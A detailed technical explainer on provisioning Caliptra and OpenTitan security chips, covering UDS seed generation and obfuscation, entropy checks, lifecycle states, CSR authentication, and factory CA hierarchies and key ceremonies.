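Caliptra stores a 512-bit UDS seed in its fuses. CHIPS Alliance gives vendors two ways to produce it in Caliptra 2.0. The first uses Caliptra's internal random number generator. The tester requests a seed while the chip is in its manufacturing state, and the ROM confirms that state before reading 512 bits from the generator. According to CHIPS Alliance, the ROM then passes the bits to the fuse controller 32 or 64 at a time and has the controller compute a digest, a check value that also locks that part of the fuses. The ROM reports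 only success or failure, so the tester does not need access to the seed.

This route requires Caliptra's subsystem mode, in which Caliptra comes with its own fuse and lifecycle controllers. In passive mode, the surrounding chip handles the fuses, as it did with Caliptra 1.0.

On the second route, an HSM or another source outside Caliptra produces the 512 bits and sends them to the fuse controller. On both routes, Caliptra later derives its IDevID key from these bits and produces a certificate signing request.

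The draft of version 2.1 adds a third route, which mixes the chip's random output with a value from the factory, much like Google's combined scheme. Its list of routes gives a seed length of 384 bits, but its instructions still refer to 512. The draft also doesn't explain how the mixing works. Caliptra's random number generator might provide a way, since it can combine its noise with up to 384 bits of outside data. But the same command has a setting that uses only the outside data, and if it were turned on by mistake, whoever supplied the data would know the whole secret.

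### Why Caliptra obfuscates the seed

At each cold reset, Caliptra's hardware uses an obfuscation key to decrypt the seed in the fuses, and the result is the UDS. The factory writes a random number as the seed and does not have to encrypt it first, because decrypting a random number with a fixed key gives another number that is just as random. After decryption, the ROM has the hardware clear its working copies of the seed and the key.

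As a result, handling the seed does not expose the UDS to an HSM or tester. Someone who reads the fuses under a microscope or intercepts the seed between the fuses and Caliptra does not learn the UDS either. A dishonest worker who writes a chosen seed into a chip also cannot predict that chip's UDS.

All of this depends on the obfuscation key staying secret. CHIPS Alliance's threat analysis describes it as a class key in the RTL, the source code for the circuit, so the vendor's designers and the foundry could find it. A class key is the same in every chip of the design, and eMemory warns in Design & Reuse that an attacker who reverse-engineers one chip defeats the obfuscation for the whole product line. The attacker would still need a chip's seed to impersonate it. But if a test house had kept a list of seeds, an attacker who obtained it could work out the secret of every chip on the list.

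The same threat analysis lists the obfuscation key among "die unique assets", which does not fit a key shared by a whole class. A separate key for each die would limit the damage from reverse engineering to one chip, but the vendor would then have to generate and protect a second secret in every chip.

Obfuscation also makes it harder to prepare certificates in advance. An HSM would need both the seed and the obfuscation key to compute a Caliptra chip's public key before the chip exists. CHIPS Alliance advises vendors to consider whether the equipment that injects seeds could use the obfuscation key to leak the UDS. That equipment doesn't need the obfuscation key if the chip produces the certificate request itself.

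OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes an open-source security chip that divides the secret in a similar way. Its hardware derives the first identity key from a root key in the fuses and a second secret built into the logic gates. It also mixes in a hash of the ROM, the chip's lifecycle and debug state, and its device identifier. An attacker who reads only the fuses or only the gates can't compute the key.

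### How much randomness is enough

Neither obfuscation nor a long seed can make up for poor randomness. A generator that calculates all 512 bits of its output from a 40-bit starting value can produce only 2^40 different seeds, about 1.1 trillion. Two chips of the same Caliptra design with the same seed and obfuscation key have the same UDS and IDevID key.

For N chips, there are N(N−1)/2 possible pairs. If each secret contains b bits of real randomness, the chance that the two chips in a pair match is 1 in 2^b. The expected number of matching pairs is therefore:

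`N(N−1)/2 ÷ 2^b`

Ten million chips form about 50 trillion pairs. If each chip's secret had 40 bits of randomness, about 45 of those pairs would share a secret. With 256 bits, the expected number is about 4 × 10^-64. Google requires a Unique Device Secret (UDS) of at least 256 bits, produced from at least 512 bits of raw entropy.

The faulty generator would put all ten million chips at risk, not just the roughly 90 with a duplicate. An attacker who understood the generator could try all 2^40 starting values, compute the public key for each, and compare the results with published certificates. At a million attempts a second, this would reveal every chip's secret in less than two weeks. With Caliptra, the attacker would also need the obfuscation key.

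A factory could detect the fault by comparing the public keys in the certificate signing requests. The vendor can store a hash of each key and stop the line if the same hash appears under two chip serial numbers. A match is especially easy to spot with Caliptra because CHIPS Alliance's rules require the certificate's serial number to be computed from the public key, so two chips with the same UDS would need certificates with the same serial number. The comparison has to cover every test site and issuing CA, or it will miss duplicates from different sites. After a match, the vendor should suspect every chip that used the same type of generator.

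The same comparison can also catch injection equipment that writes one good seed into several chips. It would not work as well for OpenTitan, which mixes the device identifier into the key, so two chips with the same root key would still have different public keys.

A small trial run would probably miss the 40-bit fault. Among 10,000 chips, the chance that any two share a secret is about 1 in 22,000, and it takes about 1.5 million chips before one matching pair is expected. With 64-bit secrets, even ten million chips would almost certainly have no duplicates, although 64 bits is far below Google's minimum. Finding no duplicates is therefore weak evidence that the secrets are hard to guess.

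Caliptra also tests its noise source while the chip is running. By default, one test fails if a noise line repeats the same bit 41 times in a row. Another counts the ones in a block of bits and fails if there are too many or too few. In CHIPS Alliance's example, a source with half a bit of entropy per output bit has an upper limit of roughly 820 ones in 1,024 bits. These limits are loose so that healthy chips almost never fail. The tests can detect a stuck or heavily biased noise line, but a generator that expands a 40-bit value into a random-looking stream would pass.

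To find that kind of fault, engineers have to examine the noise before processing makes it look random. Caliptra has a bypass mode that outputs the noise without the usual conditioning. Before mass production begins, a vendor can use this mode to collect long samples from chips across different wafers, temperatures and voltages, and estimate how much randomness the source provides.

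## Provisioning and certifying a chip on the test line

Once the vendor has chosen a source for the UDS and checked its randomness, the rest of the work happens in the factory, one chip at a time. The foundry delivers silicon wafers, each carrying many copies of the chip, called dies. In the first test, known as wafer sort or chip probe, a machine touches needles to each die to find the ones that work. Other machines then cut the wafer apart and package the working dies, which go through final test. In both tests, the tester powers the chip, exchanges data with it and can write its fuses.

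CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide describes the steps that turn blank silicon into a finished Caliptra chip. It presents them as if one tester did them all at final test, although a vendor may spread them over several stages. The guide is only advice, and a vendor can depart from it and still use the Caliptra trademark.

### From blank silicon to a production chip

A circuit called the lifecycle controller records which lifecycle stage a chip has reached and controls which debug access is open. The tester can look inside the chip through JTAG and design-for-test (DFT) circuits. JTAG is a serial port through which an engineer can stop a processor, read its memory and load programs. DFT circuits link the chip's internal storage cells into long scan chains, so that the tester can read and set the cells directly. The vendor needs both wide open while looking for defects, but either could expose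 a secret, so both need to be mostly closed before the chip holds any secrets.

The guide gives this order of states, with the fuses for each:

| State | Fuses to write | Debug and test access |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | None | Lifecycle controller only |
| TestUnlocked 0–7 | Test data, lifecycle tokens, manufacturing debug token | Full JTAG and DFT |
| TestLocked 0–7 | None | Lifecycle controller only |
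| Manuf | UDS seed, hashes of firmware-signing keys, certificate attributes, hashes of debug keys | Lifecycle controller, plus a chip-level port if the vendor enables it |
| Prod | Field entropy, revocation bits, minimum security versions, spare vendor fuses | Lifecycle controller only, unless someone unlocks debug with a signature |
| ProdEnd | As in Prod | Lifecycle controller only |
| RMA (return for repair) | None | Full JTAG and DFT |
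| Scrap | Erasure of secrets | Lifecycle controller only |

Every chip starts in the **Raw** state, with all its fuses at zero and almost all its functions off. The tester moves the chip out of this state by sending a password called the raw unlock token. A blank chip's fuses don't hold a password yet, so the designers build the token into the circuit, and it is the same in every chip of that design.

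The chip is then in **TestUnlocked**, where the tester has full access. The tester runs the wafer-sort tests and writes the tokens that will authorize later state changes. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification* (2025), the fuses hold only a hash of each lifecycle token, so reading the fuses does not reveal the tokens. If the chip must go to another site, the tester can move it to **TestLocked**, which closes access again. The fuse map has room for seven test-unlock tokens, enough to lock and reopen a chip seven times.

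Another token moves the chip to **Manuf**, the manufacturing state, where it gets its identity. The tester writes the hashes of the keys that will verify firmware, up to eight hashes of keys that can later authorize debugging, and 96 bytes of certificate attributes. It also has the chip generate its UDS seed, or injects one from outside. The digest then locks the seed's fuses.

CHIPS Alliance's guide is inconsistent about debug access in Manuf. Its text describes access as open again, but its access table lists only the lifecycle controller and the optional chip-level port. An engineer needs a separate debug unlock to reach the processors. According to CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification, the engineer sets a request bit and a debug-intent signal, then sends a 256-bit token, and the ROM compares the token's SHA-512 hash with the one in the fuses. The table is the safer reading for a vendor,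 because the chip's real secret is already in its fuses by this point.

After certification, the tester moves the chip to **Prod** or **ProdEnd**, and it can ship. The fuses that can still be changed are mainly those an owner or vendor needs in the field, such as field entropy. In Prod, an engineer can unlock debugging at one of up to eight levels, each with its own keys. The chip sends its identifier and a new random number, and the engineer returns both, signed with ECDSA and ML-DSA. The ROM checks the public keys against that level's hash in the fuses before it checks the signatures.

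The access table shows no such unlock for ProdEnd. The guide is unclear about this state too, listing it as a shipping state in one place and describing it as the end of a chip's working life in another. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a set of slides by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues from Google and Microsoft, treats it as a working state with limited debug access and notes that Caliptra's lifecycle controller derives from OpenTitan's. In OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, the state of the same name works exactly like normal production except that the chip can never enter the repair state.

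A chip cannot return to an earlier state because its state is stored in fuses, and no command, firmware bug or stolen token can restore a blown fuse. Trippel and colleagues describe the state as a 48-byte counter that only goes up. Someone with the right equipment might blow more fuses, but OpenTitan treats any pattern it does not recognize as invalid and shuts the chip down as completely as if the owner had scrapped it. If the state could go back, a thief could return a finished chip to TestUnlocked and try to read its secrets through the scan chains.

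### How the chip gets its certificate

Certification happens in Manuf, after the seed is in place. In CHIPS Alliance's main specification, the tester restarts the chip and pauses it just before Caliptra's processor starts. It then sets a bit in a service register to request a certificate signing request (CSR) and lets the chip continue.

Caliptra's ROM derives the IDevID keys from the UDS, as it will at every later cold boot. It then builds a CSR for the ECDSA key and another for the ML-DSA key, signs each with the matching private key, and verifies the signatures, which would expose a fault in the signing hardware. The ROM puts both CSRs into a shared memory buffer and sets a "ready" flag. The tester reads them and clears the request bit, and the ROM continues.

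One 8,272-byte envelope holds both requests, with most of the space reserved for the ML-DSA request. The last 64 bytes are an HMAC, which Caliptra 2.0 added. The tester forwards the envelope to the CA's HSM, preferably over an isolated factory network. The HSM recomputes the HMAC with its own copy of the key and signs the certificates if the two values match.

CHIPS Alliance requires the CA to copy the chip's requested extensions into the certificate. The certificate also includes the manufacturer serial number that the tester has already written into the chip's fuses. If the tester writes a wrong number, the CA will still sign the certificate unless it has a list to check the number against.

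The certificate must then be available wherever the chip goes. Under the guide, writing it to the chip is optional, because Caliptra never reads its IDevID certificate and starts normally without one. It reads only the certificate attributes in its fuses. It copies the serial number and the IDevID key identifier from these attributes into the certificates it makes at each boot, so that a verifier can link those certificates to the vendor's certificate.

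One option is to store the whole certificate in flash or another permanent memory. The reference fuse map also has a field for the certificate. The field is four bytes by default, but a vendor can enlarge it to hold a complete certificate for both algorithms.

The other option saves storage by keeping only the CA's signature and rebuilding the certificate from a template. The rebuilt certificate must match the original byte for byte, or the signature will not verify. A vendor therefore has to keep old versions of its template for chips it has already certified, and if each certificate contains its real date of issue, the vendor has to store that too. The software also has to identify the CA that signed, and the 16 bytes of fuses that CHIPS Alliance sets aside for an HSM identifier can help with this.

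### How someone could substitute a request

With Caliptra 1.0 alone, the CA had no good way to tell whether a CSR came from a chip. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that someone between the chip and the CA could submit their own CSR for a key pair that no chip holds.

If the attacker replaced a real chip's request with the forged one, the real chip would get a certificate that did not match its key, and someone might notice. Sending the forged request as an extra one is less conspicuous because every real chip still gets its proper certificate. The only trace is that the CA has issued more certificates than the factory has shipped chips.

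The HMAC in version 2.0 prevents anyone who does not know the HMAC key from using this route, because altering even one bit of the request would make the HMAC check fail. Forwarding an unchanged request still works, as it must, but sending it twice gains nothing because the CA would only certify the same key again.

The ROM specification describes the HMAC in two different ways. In its list of steps, the ROM computes a separate HMAC over the digest of each request, but in its description of the envelope, a single HMAC covers everything before it. An engineer writing the HSM's check will need to confirm in the ROM's source code which of these the chip does.

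The protection depends on the HMAC key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* describes it as a 512-bit value that the chip's designers supply shortly before they send the finished design to the foundry, so every chip made from that design has the same key, as does the HSM. CHIPS Alliance tells designers to protect the key "from common knowledge" and to keep the cells that hold it off the scan chains. Caliptra loads the key only when it powers up in the manufacturing state, so a chip that has shipped should not be able to authenticate a request.

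These measures protect the key from someone at the test house with an ordinary tester. But the foundry, the vendor's designers and anyone who reverse-engineers one chip could find the HMAC key, just as they could find the obfuscation key. Any of them could then forge requests that the HSM would accept, for any number of chips that don't exist.

If the HMAC key leaks, the vendor cannot replace it in existing chips. It would have to change the design and find another way to recognize genuine requests until the new chips arrived. Identities certified before the leak would remain sound, since certified chips no longer need the key. However, the vendor might not know when the key leaked, and forged certificates would look the same as genuine ones.

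The HMAC check also accepts genuine chips that the vendor didn't order. If the foundry makes 11,000 chips when the vendor ordered 10,000, the extra thousand contain the right key and would produce valid requests. To exclude them, the CA needs a list of expected chips, or at least a limit on the number of certificates for each batch. And if someone copied a chip's UDS seed as it entered the chip, and also knew the obfuscation key, the HMAC would still authenticate the chip's public key even though that person could derive the matching private key.

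### OpenTitan's two-stage answer

OpenTitan, the open-source security chip, receives its authentication key later. Its *Provisioning System* wiki page, last edited in June 2025, describes a process involving the chip, the tester, and a provisioning appliance, which is a server that manages tokens and signs certificates.

At chip probe, the tester unlocks the blank die, loads a small program and requests three values from the appliance: two 128-bit tokens for entering and leaving the test state, and a 256-bit wafer authentication secret. The die stores these values and reports its device identifier.

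At final test, which another company may run, the tester unlocks the packaged chip and loads firmware that sets most of the public configuration. The tester then uses the test-exit token to move the chip into production, which disables the debug and test interfaces. The chip receives or generates its device secrets only after that step. OpenTitan's hardware enforces this order by preventing anyone from installing the root secrets while the chip is blank or unlocked for testing.

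The chip then produces its certificate data and authenticates it with a key derived from the wafer authentication secret. The tester passes the data and its authentication to the appliance, which checks the authentication before signing. As with Caliptra's HMAC, this prevents a forger who does not know the secret from getting a certificate.

The important difference is that OpenTitan's secret is not in the design files, so the foundry cannot learn it from them. An overproduced die has no secret unless someone also takes it through chip probe. The name suggests that each wafer has its own secret. If so, a leak would expose the dies from one wafer instead of every chip of the design. The vendor can also change the secret for the next wafer without changing the silicon.

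Chip probe is the weak point because the equipment there presumably handles the secret in readable form. Someone who recorded the secret there and also had access to the line at final test could forge requests. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, an earlier and more detailed specification, states explicitly that the foundry and the test house must not collude to attack the authentication step. This assumption is hard to defend if one company does both jobs. Under that specification, neither the foundry nor the test house is trusted with secrets, and the only trusted components on the factory floor are the chip itself and the appliance with its HSM.

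An optional step in the same specification would help with extra chips. The factory can collect device identifiers at wafer test and send them to a provisioning service, which passes them to the appliance at final test. The appliance then has a list of expected dies and could refuse a request from any other. The newer wiki page adds that testers must present a token for the product they are working on and can also have their own certificates.

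OpenTitan and Caliptra certify their chips in different states. OpenTitan's keys depend on the lifecycle state, so an identity created in the test state would disappear when the chip moved to production. OpenTitan therefore has to certify the chip in the state in which it ships. Caliptra's IDevID depends on the UDS and a fixed label, so it stays the same when the chip moves from Manuf to Prod. The drawback is that the chip has its permanent secret for a period before it reaches its final state. During that period, someone with a leaked manufacturing debug token could open the chip's JTAG, but only after the hardware had cleared or replaced the real secrets.

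### Who signs when the buyer differs

The company that signs the certificate depends on whom the chip is for. Trippel and colleagues describe three arrangements for Caliptra.

In the first case, one company designs the chip and runs it in its own data centers. Its testers provision the UDS and collect the CSRs, and its CA signs them. The company can sign the requests while the chip is on the line, or send them to a secure database and sign them later.

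In the second case, a vendor builds the chip for a single customer. The vendor's tester provisions the UDS and collects the CSR, which the vendor sends to the customer instead of signing. The chip ships with its UDS but no IDevID certificate, and the customer's CA certifies it on arrival. If a crate goes missing in transit, the customer can decline to certify the chips in it. The customer still needs a reason to believe the CSRs came from real chips. It can check the HMACs itself, which requires a copy of the HMAC key, or rely on the vendor to check them.

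In the third case, the vendor sells to anyone. It does all the provisioning and signs the certificates with its own CA. The chips ship complete except for field entropy, which the buyer can add.

The arrangements differ in how much assurance they give someone outside both companies. Only a chip sold openly comes with a certificate from a company that doesn't operate it. In the other two cases, the operator's own CA certifies the operator's chips, so an outsider would learn little from the certificates about whether the operator had invented or hidden chips. A vendor that built chips for one customer could still help the outsider check, because it handled every CSR and could keep a list of the public keys.

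### Faults on the line and how they show

The chip usually reports a failed fuse write. The ROM reports on the UDS seed, and the fuse controller has error codes for hardware malfunctions, correctable and uncorrectable read errors, and attempts to change a blown bit back to zero. The controller also requires the data, address and command of each write to come from the same source. If they don't, it cancels the write and accepts no more writes until a cold restart.

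Retrying a failed seed write is often a mistake because the ROM draws a new random number for each attempt. If the first attempt blew some of the seed's fuses, the new number will almost certainly have zeros at a few of those positions, and the write will fail again. A vendor that finds a half-written seed should normally scrap the chip.

The controller writes to fuse memory twice for each change of lifecycle state, and the second write may program bits that are already set. CHIPS Alliance describes this as expected and safe, but some suppliers' fuse memories may reject it with a blank-write error. The controller cannot recover from that error during a state change, so the change fails. The vendor should find such an incompatibility in its first samples, well before mass production.

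Skipping the reset after writing secret fuses is a more dangerous fault because it produces no error. The fuse controller copies these fuses into working registers at power-on, so CHIPS Alliance requires a reset after the fuses are written. Without it, the tester might get a CSR for a key derived from the old, blank seed. The HMAC would still be correct because the chip is genuine. After the next restart, the chip would have its real key, but its certificate would be for a different one. Every chip handled this way would request a certificate for the same public key, so the comparison of public keys that catches poor random number generators would also expose this fault at the second chip.

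**A retested chip** may be certified twice, because a dirty contact or a crashed test program can send it back through the line after the CA has signed. If the chip is still in Manuf, it produces a CSR for the same key as before, because its seed is locked. Both certificates have the same serial number, which comes from the key. The vendor's records should therefore show two signatures for one public key on a single chip. A faulty generator would instead put the same public key on two chips.

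Certifying the same key twice does little harm if both certificates have the same content, because either signature will verify. If the CA changed its template between the two, the chip has to keep the signature that matches the template in its firmware. The simplest rule is for the CA to return the existing certificate when it receives a key it has already certified for that chip. Anyone who uses the CA's records to count chips should count public keys instead of signatures.

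When one tester handles many chips in parallel and the CA's responses come back out of order, a chip can receive **a certificate meant for another chip**. Caliptra doesn't read the certificate, so it won't detect the mix-up. If the chip stores the full certificate, the certificate looks valid on its own, but the chip's signatures don't verify against the public key in it. If the chip stores only the CA's signature, the rebuilt certificate fails verification because it combines the chip's own public key with a signature made for another chip's certificate.

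OpenTitan's earlier specification includes two checks against a mix-up. First, the appliance returns each certificate with the device identifier and an authentication code over both, and the chip verifies this code before it installs the certificate. Second, after loading the factory software, the chip derives its identity key again and checks it against the certificate, and the tester records the result. Caliptra's published sequence goes straight from storing the certificate to production. A vendor would do well to add OpenTitan's second check before that move by restarting the chip, reading back its public key and the certificate, and checking that they agree. This would also catch the missing reset. If the vendor finds the mismatch only after shipment, it can still correct the pairing from its records, but someone has to update the customer's machines.

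**Losing the connection to the CA** stops the line if every chip must wait for its certificate. OpenTitan reduces this risk by putting the appliance and its HSM in the factory, so each chip can get its signature over the local network. The appliance still needs an outside connection to receive its own credentials and to send finished certificates to a registry. OpenTitan requires the appliance to hold messages during an interruption and send them later.

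A Caliptra vendor can also save the CSRs and sign them after the connection returns, since the chip doesn't need the certificate to start. The tester must collect each CSR and its HMAC before moving the chip to Prod, because in Prod the chip no longer loads the HMAC key. After signing, someone has to deliver the signatures to the chips or publish the certificates where customers can fetch them. Until then, the vendor has chips in inventory with no certificates in its records, and should not ship them.

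A verifier can detect at the first attestation that a chip left the test line in the wrong lifecycle state. Caliptra's firmware certificate marks a chip still in the Manuf state as not secure, and an unprovisioned chip as not configured. A verifier that checks these flags will reject the chip even if its IDevID certificate is valid.

**A chip returned for repair** loses its identity. To find out why it failed, the vendor's engineers may need the scan chains and JTAG, which are closed in production. They can fully open both by permanently moving the chip to the RMA ("return material authorization") state. CHIPS Alliance no longer counts such a chip as part of the working fleet, and OpenTitan describes the state as terminal, so the customer gets a replacement with a different identity.

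Because the token that opens this state would be valuable to a thief, OpenTitan makes a different one for each chip. The appliance writes only the token's hash to the chip, encrypts the token itself to a key in an offline HSM, and keeps no copy, so someone who breaks into the appliance later will find no tokens. With Caliptra, the engineer also has to hold one of the chip's pins high until the change is complete, so a stolen token alone is not enough to open the state over a network.

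The vendor could also abuse the token, but OpenTitan limits what the vendor would gain. Before the chip enters RMA, the hardware erases everything the owner stored in its flash memory. Entering RMA also changes the chip's keys, so the vendor cannot impersonate the owner's device or decrypt data the owner protected with the old keys.

If a problem can be debugged without the scan chains inside Caliptra, an engineer can use the signed debug unlock in Prod and return the chip to service after a cold restart, with its identity intact. OpenTitan's designers rejected this option as too dangerous because an outsider could take control of the device without the processor detecting it.

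When nobody needs the chip any more, the vendor can move it to Scrap from any state without a token. Since a blown fuse cannot return to zero, Caliptra erases a secret by blowing the remaining fuses that store it, so that every bit reads as one. The ROM first erases a marker that would otherwise cause errors if the power failed halfway, then the seed, then its digest, and checks each result. The chip can never again derive its IDevID key, but the certificate for that key remains valid until the vendor revokes it.

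## Setting up the certificate authority and its signing hardware

A thief with the CA's private key could certify chips that don't exist, so the vendor wants to lock that key away. But the production line needs signatures all day. Richardson warns that making the key too hard to reach is also dangerous, because technical staff may build workarounds to work faster.

Vendors usually deal with this conflict by having several CA keys. The root key stays offline in an HSM and certifies a few other CAs, which are online to sign device certificates. Richardson calls this a three-level system because he counts the device certificates as a level. The Swedish network camera maker Axis (2023) counts only the CAs, so it calls the system two-tier. A vendor with many products and factories can add another tier, so that each product has an intermediate CA and each factory has an issuing CA below it.

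### What each level limits

An offline root is slow to use because staff carry each request to it by hand. Richardson says this can take days, or even months if opening the room requires several keys at once. The delay hardly matters for a root that signs a few certificates a year, but it is too long for any production line.

The levels limit the damage if someone steals a CA key. They also help if the vendor loses access to a key but nobody else has it.

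| Key | If someone steals it | If the vendor loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Thief can create CAs for any product, and every verifier must stop trusting the root | Existing CAs keep working, but the vendor can't add or replace an intermediate |
| Product intermediate | Thief can create issuing CAs for that product | Existing factories keep working, but a new factory needs a new intermediate |
| Factory issuing CA | Thief can certify false chips, until the vendor revokes that one CA | That CA stops issuing until the intermediate certifies a replacement |

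Losing a CA's signing key is normally less serious than having it stolen, because certificates already signed with the key remain trustworthy. But loss is more serious if verifiers require a current revocation list, a signed list of the certificates a CA has withdrawn. Nobody can sign a new list without the key, so once the last list expires, those verifiers will reject every chip the CA certified. Richardson notes that some organizations deliberately destroy a root key after using it to certify enough CAs for its expected lifespan. Nobody can then steal the key, but the owner can't use it to revoke an intermediate CA whose key is stolen.

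Even without getting the key, an attacker may trick a CA into signing a certificate it shouldn't. The vendor can revoke the wrongful certificates and keep the same key, but it needs good records to find them.

The table is correct only if a key for one product is useless for another, which signatures alone do not guarantee. A thief with the issuing key of a factory that makes network switches could sign a certificate that names an AI processor. A verifier that checks only whether the chain ends at the vendor's root would accept it. The vendor can put restrictions in the CA's own certificate, such as limits on which names the CA may certify and whether it may create further CAs. Axis's practice statement sets no rule on name restrictions. Without name restrictions, the verifier has to check that the chain passes through the right intermediate for the product.

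The number of issuing CAs also affects how many chips are involved when a signing key is stolen. Suppose a vendor certifies ten million chips with 20 issuing CAs, half a million with each. If someone steals one CA's signing key, a verifier can't tell that CA's genuine certificates from forged ones by their signatures, so half a million real chips need new certificates or a check against the vendor's records. With 40 CAs, only 250,000 chips would need this, but the vendor would have twice as many keys to guard. Richardson suggests that manufacturers describe their systems partly by how long each subordinate CA stays in use and how many identities it signs in that time.

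### NVIDIA's chain for its switch trays

NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes a chain with all these levels for the TPMs in NVIDIA's switch trays, which connect the processors in a rack to one another. The NVIDIA Identity Root CA is at the top, and a service called ISS ORCA stores and manages it. The root certifies the TPM Identity intermediate, whose key NVIDIA keeps at its headquarters. That intermediate certifies the provisioning-facility CAs, and each manufacturing facility has more than one.

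The facility CAs certify each tray's initial attestation key, whose private half is in the TPM. A facility with several CAs can keep working if it loses one. NVIDIA could also revoke a stolen facility CA without affecting the trays that other facilities certified.

The TPM also contains an endorsement key, which can only decrypt and is certified by the TPM's manufacturer. This key lets NVIDIA check certificate requests in a way that Caliptra's vendors can't. In the standard TPM procedure, a CA encrypts a random value to the endorsement key and names the attestation key it is about to certify. The TPM releases the value only if it holds both keys, so a forger with a key pair on a laptop would fail. The CA doesn't need to share a secret with the chip, but it does have to trust the TPM manufacturer's CA.

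A second NVIDIA hierarchy has the same structure. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists a root called the NVIDIA Platform Identity CA, an intermediate for the switch trays of the VR NVL product line, and four issuing CAs below it, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. NVIDIA may have retired, reserved or never created CAs with the missing numbers, and the list doesn't show which.

NVIDIA publishes a fingerprint for each of these certificates, a SHA-256 hash that a verifier can compare with the file it downloaded. However, the fingerprints are on the same web page as the download links, so someone who took over the page could replace both. A careful verifier would get the root's fingerprint another way, such as from a purchase contract.

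NVIDIA describes its Device Identity Services (NDIS) as a public-key infrastructure for its devices, and the NDIS site has a section for certificate policies. A certificate policy sets the rules for a CA, and a certification practice statement describes how the CA follows them. A buyer needs both to judge how much to trust a certificate. For example, Axis's practice statement explains in detail how the company protects its CA keys, but refers readers to the policy for building security, staff background checks, audit logs and the response to a stolen key.

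NDIS also has a separate chain for CoRIM bundles, the files of reference measurements that verifiers use to check a device's firmware. If that chain has its own root, someone who steals a factory's identity key can't use it to approve malicious firmware. Some CA software can run both hierarchies in one installation, but this weakens the separation because a dishonest administrator might be able to access both sets of keys.

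The device has to send its chain to the verifier, so it needs a copy of the upper certificates. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes a network adapter whose device image contains the upper three certificates, while the factory writes only the fourth into write-protected memory. This saves protected memory, but the image has to include the certificate of whichever factory CA signed for the device. A vendor with many factory CAs must therefore put all their certificates in one image or build several images.

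### Creating the CA keys

A vendor creates its most important CA keys in a key ceremony, a scripted, witnessed procedure. Axis holds its ceremony under dual supervision and generates the keys inside HSMs certified to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. The HSM for each intermediate CA generates a key pair and a certificate signing request, and the root HSM signs the request. Axis logs the ceremony's events with timestamps in a central database.

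Two of three authorized people must take part whenever Axis generates a CA key or signs with the root key. They unlock the root HSM with physical keys and PINs, and removing the physical keys deactivates it. Destroying a CA key also requires two people. These rules are meant to stop a single dishonest or careless employee from creating a false CA.

After the ceremony, the root's HSM goes into a vault with no network connection. A network HSM holds the intermediates' keys and uses them to sign device certificates during normal operations. The two-person rule does not apply to these signatures.

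Axis has separate RSA and elliptic-curve keys at both levels. A Caliptra vendor needs CAs that can sign with both ECDSA and ML-DSA. Every level of the ML-DSA chain has to use a quantum-resistant algorithm. If an ECDSA root certified the ML-DSA issuing CA, an attacker with a large quantum computer could forge the root's signature and create another issuing CA. The vendor should therefore confirm before the first ceremony that its root HSM supports a quantum-resistant algorithm.

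Axis's CA certificates last 15 years, but the company uses each private key for only about half that time. A camera certified on the last day of a key's use still has about seven and a half years before the CA certificate expires. Caliptra's IDevID certificates have no defined expiry date, so a Caliptra chip can outlast the certificate of the CA that signed its IDevID certificate. The vendor therefore has to plan for CA replacement from the start.

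### Backups and custodians

A fire or flood could destroy the only copy of a CA key, so vendors make backups. Axis keeps its root key on a small USB HSM and a mirrored copy on another, both offline and at separate locations. It backs up each intermediate key from the network HSM to a dedicated backup HSM elsewhere. Axis also says in its statement that key pairs "are not transferred between cryptographic modules", which is hard to reconcile with the backups. Axis may mean that it never moves a key for everyday use. A vendor writing its own rules should state exactly how a key may pass from one HSM to another.

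Each backup gives a thief another target. Richardson argues that an attacker would have little reason to attack the primary site if they could attack the backup site or the people who can activate it. A backup is also more valuable for the root key than for a factory key. Without a backup, losing the root key could force every verifier to install a new root. Losing a factory key is much less disruptive, because the intermediate can certify a replacement. A vendor could reasonably have no backup of its factory keys, provided it has another way to sign revocation lists for the chips those keys certified.

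The vendor can divide the secret that unlocks a backup among several custodians so that no one person can use the backup alone. The usual method is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. It produces *n* shares, any *k* of which can recover the secret. In a two-of-three scheme, a computer picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each custodian a different point on the line. Any two custodians can combine their points to find the line and therefore the secret, but one point is no help because lines through it could cross the axis at any height. Real systems use arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, and for larger values of *k* they replace the line with a curve that takes *k* points to determine.

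Shamir suggested `n = 2k − 1`, so a bare majority of custodians can act. Axis's two-of-three rule fits this formula. Richardson points out that a majority may be hard to assemble if a disaster or pandemic stops travel. A company could instead have six custodians, three on each of two continents, and require any three. Either group could recover the key without the other, but any three dishonest custodians could also steal it.

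Richardson advises companies to keep *k*, *n* and the custodians' names secret, because an attacker could use them to work out how many people to coerce and whom. He suggests publishing only the difference between *n* and *k*, which is the number of custodians the company can lose and still have *k* left. Axis publishes both numbers, so customers have more information for judging the CA, but an attacker can also learn that two people are enough.

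The shares can be kept on smartcards in a vault, with the custodians carrying keys to it. If a lock fails, someone can drill the door open. Drilling takes time and leaves obvious damage, so a thief couldn't do it unnoticed. According to Richardson, the operators of the root key for DNSSEC, the system that authenticates internet domain names, once had to drill their vault open.

### The signing machine in the factory

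Custodians can't approve every chip, so the issuing CA needs a machine that approves or rejects signing requests automatically. Keyfactor's *Manufacturing and Device Identity Provisioning*, a guide from a company that sells CA software, describes two places to put the CA. In the first arrangement, the CA stays in the vendor's network or in the cloud, and the factory has only a registration authority, a machine that checks requests and forwards them. This keeps the signing key out of the factory, but every signature needs a working connection to the CA. In the second, the issuing CA runs on an appliance in a secured area of the factory.

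Richardson says the chip supplier typically runs the CA when a device maker buys security chips with identities already installed. The supplier may issue certificates in its own name, run a CA for the device maker, or connect its factory to the device maker's CA.

In both of Keyfactor's arrangements, the factory's computers and the CA authenticate each other with mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which each side presents a certificate. When the CA is in the factory, the computer that controls the programming equipment collects each chip's request, checks it and passes it to the CA. The CA's certificate profiles and access rules limit what that computer can obtain. A vendor could allow one test line to request only end-device certificates for one product, with a fixed name format and approved algorithms. The CA would then refuse a request for another product, or for a certificate that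 could create further CAs, even from a genuine tester.

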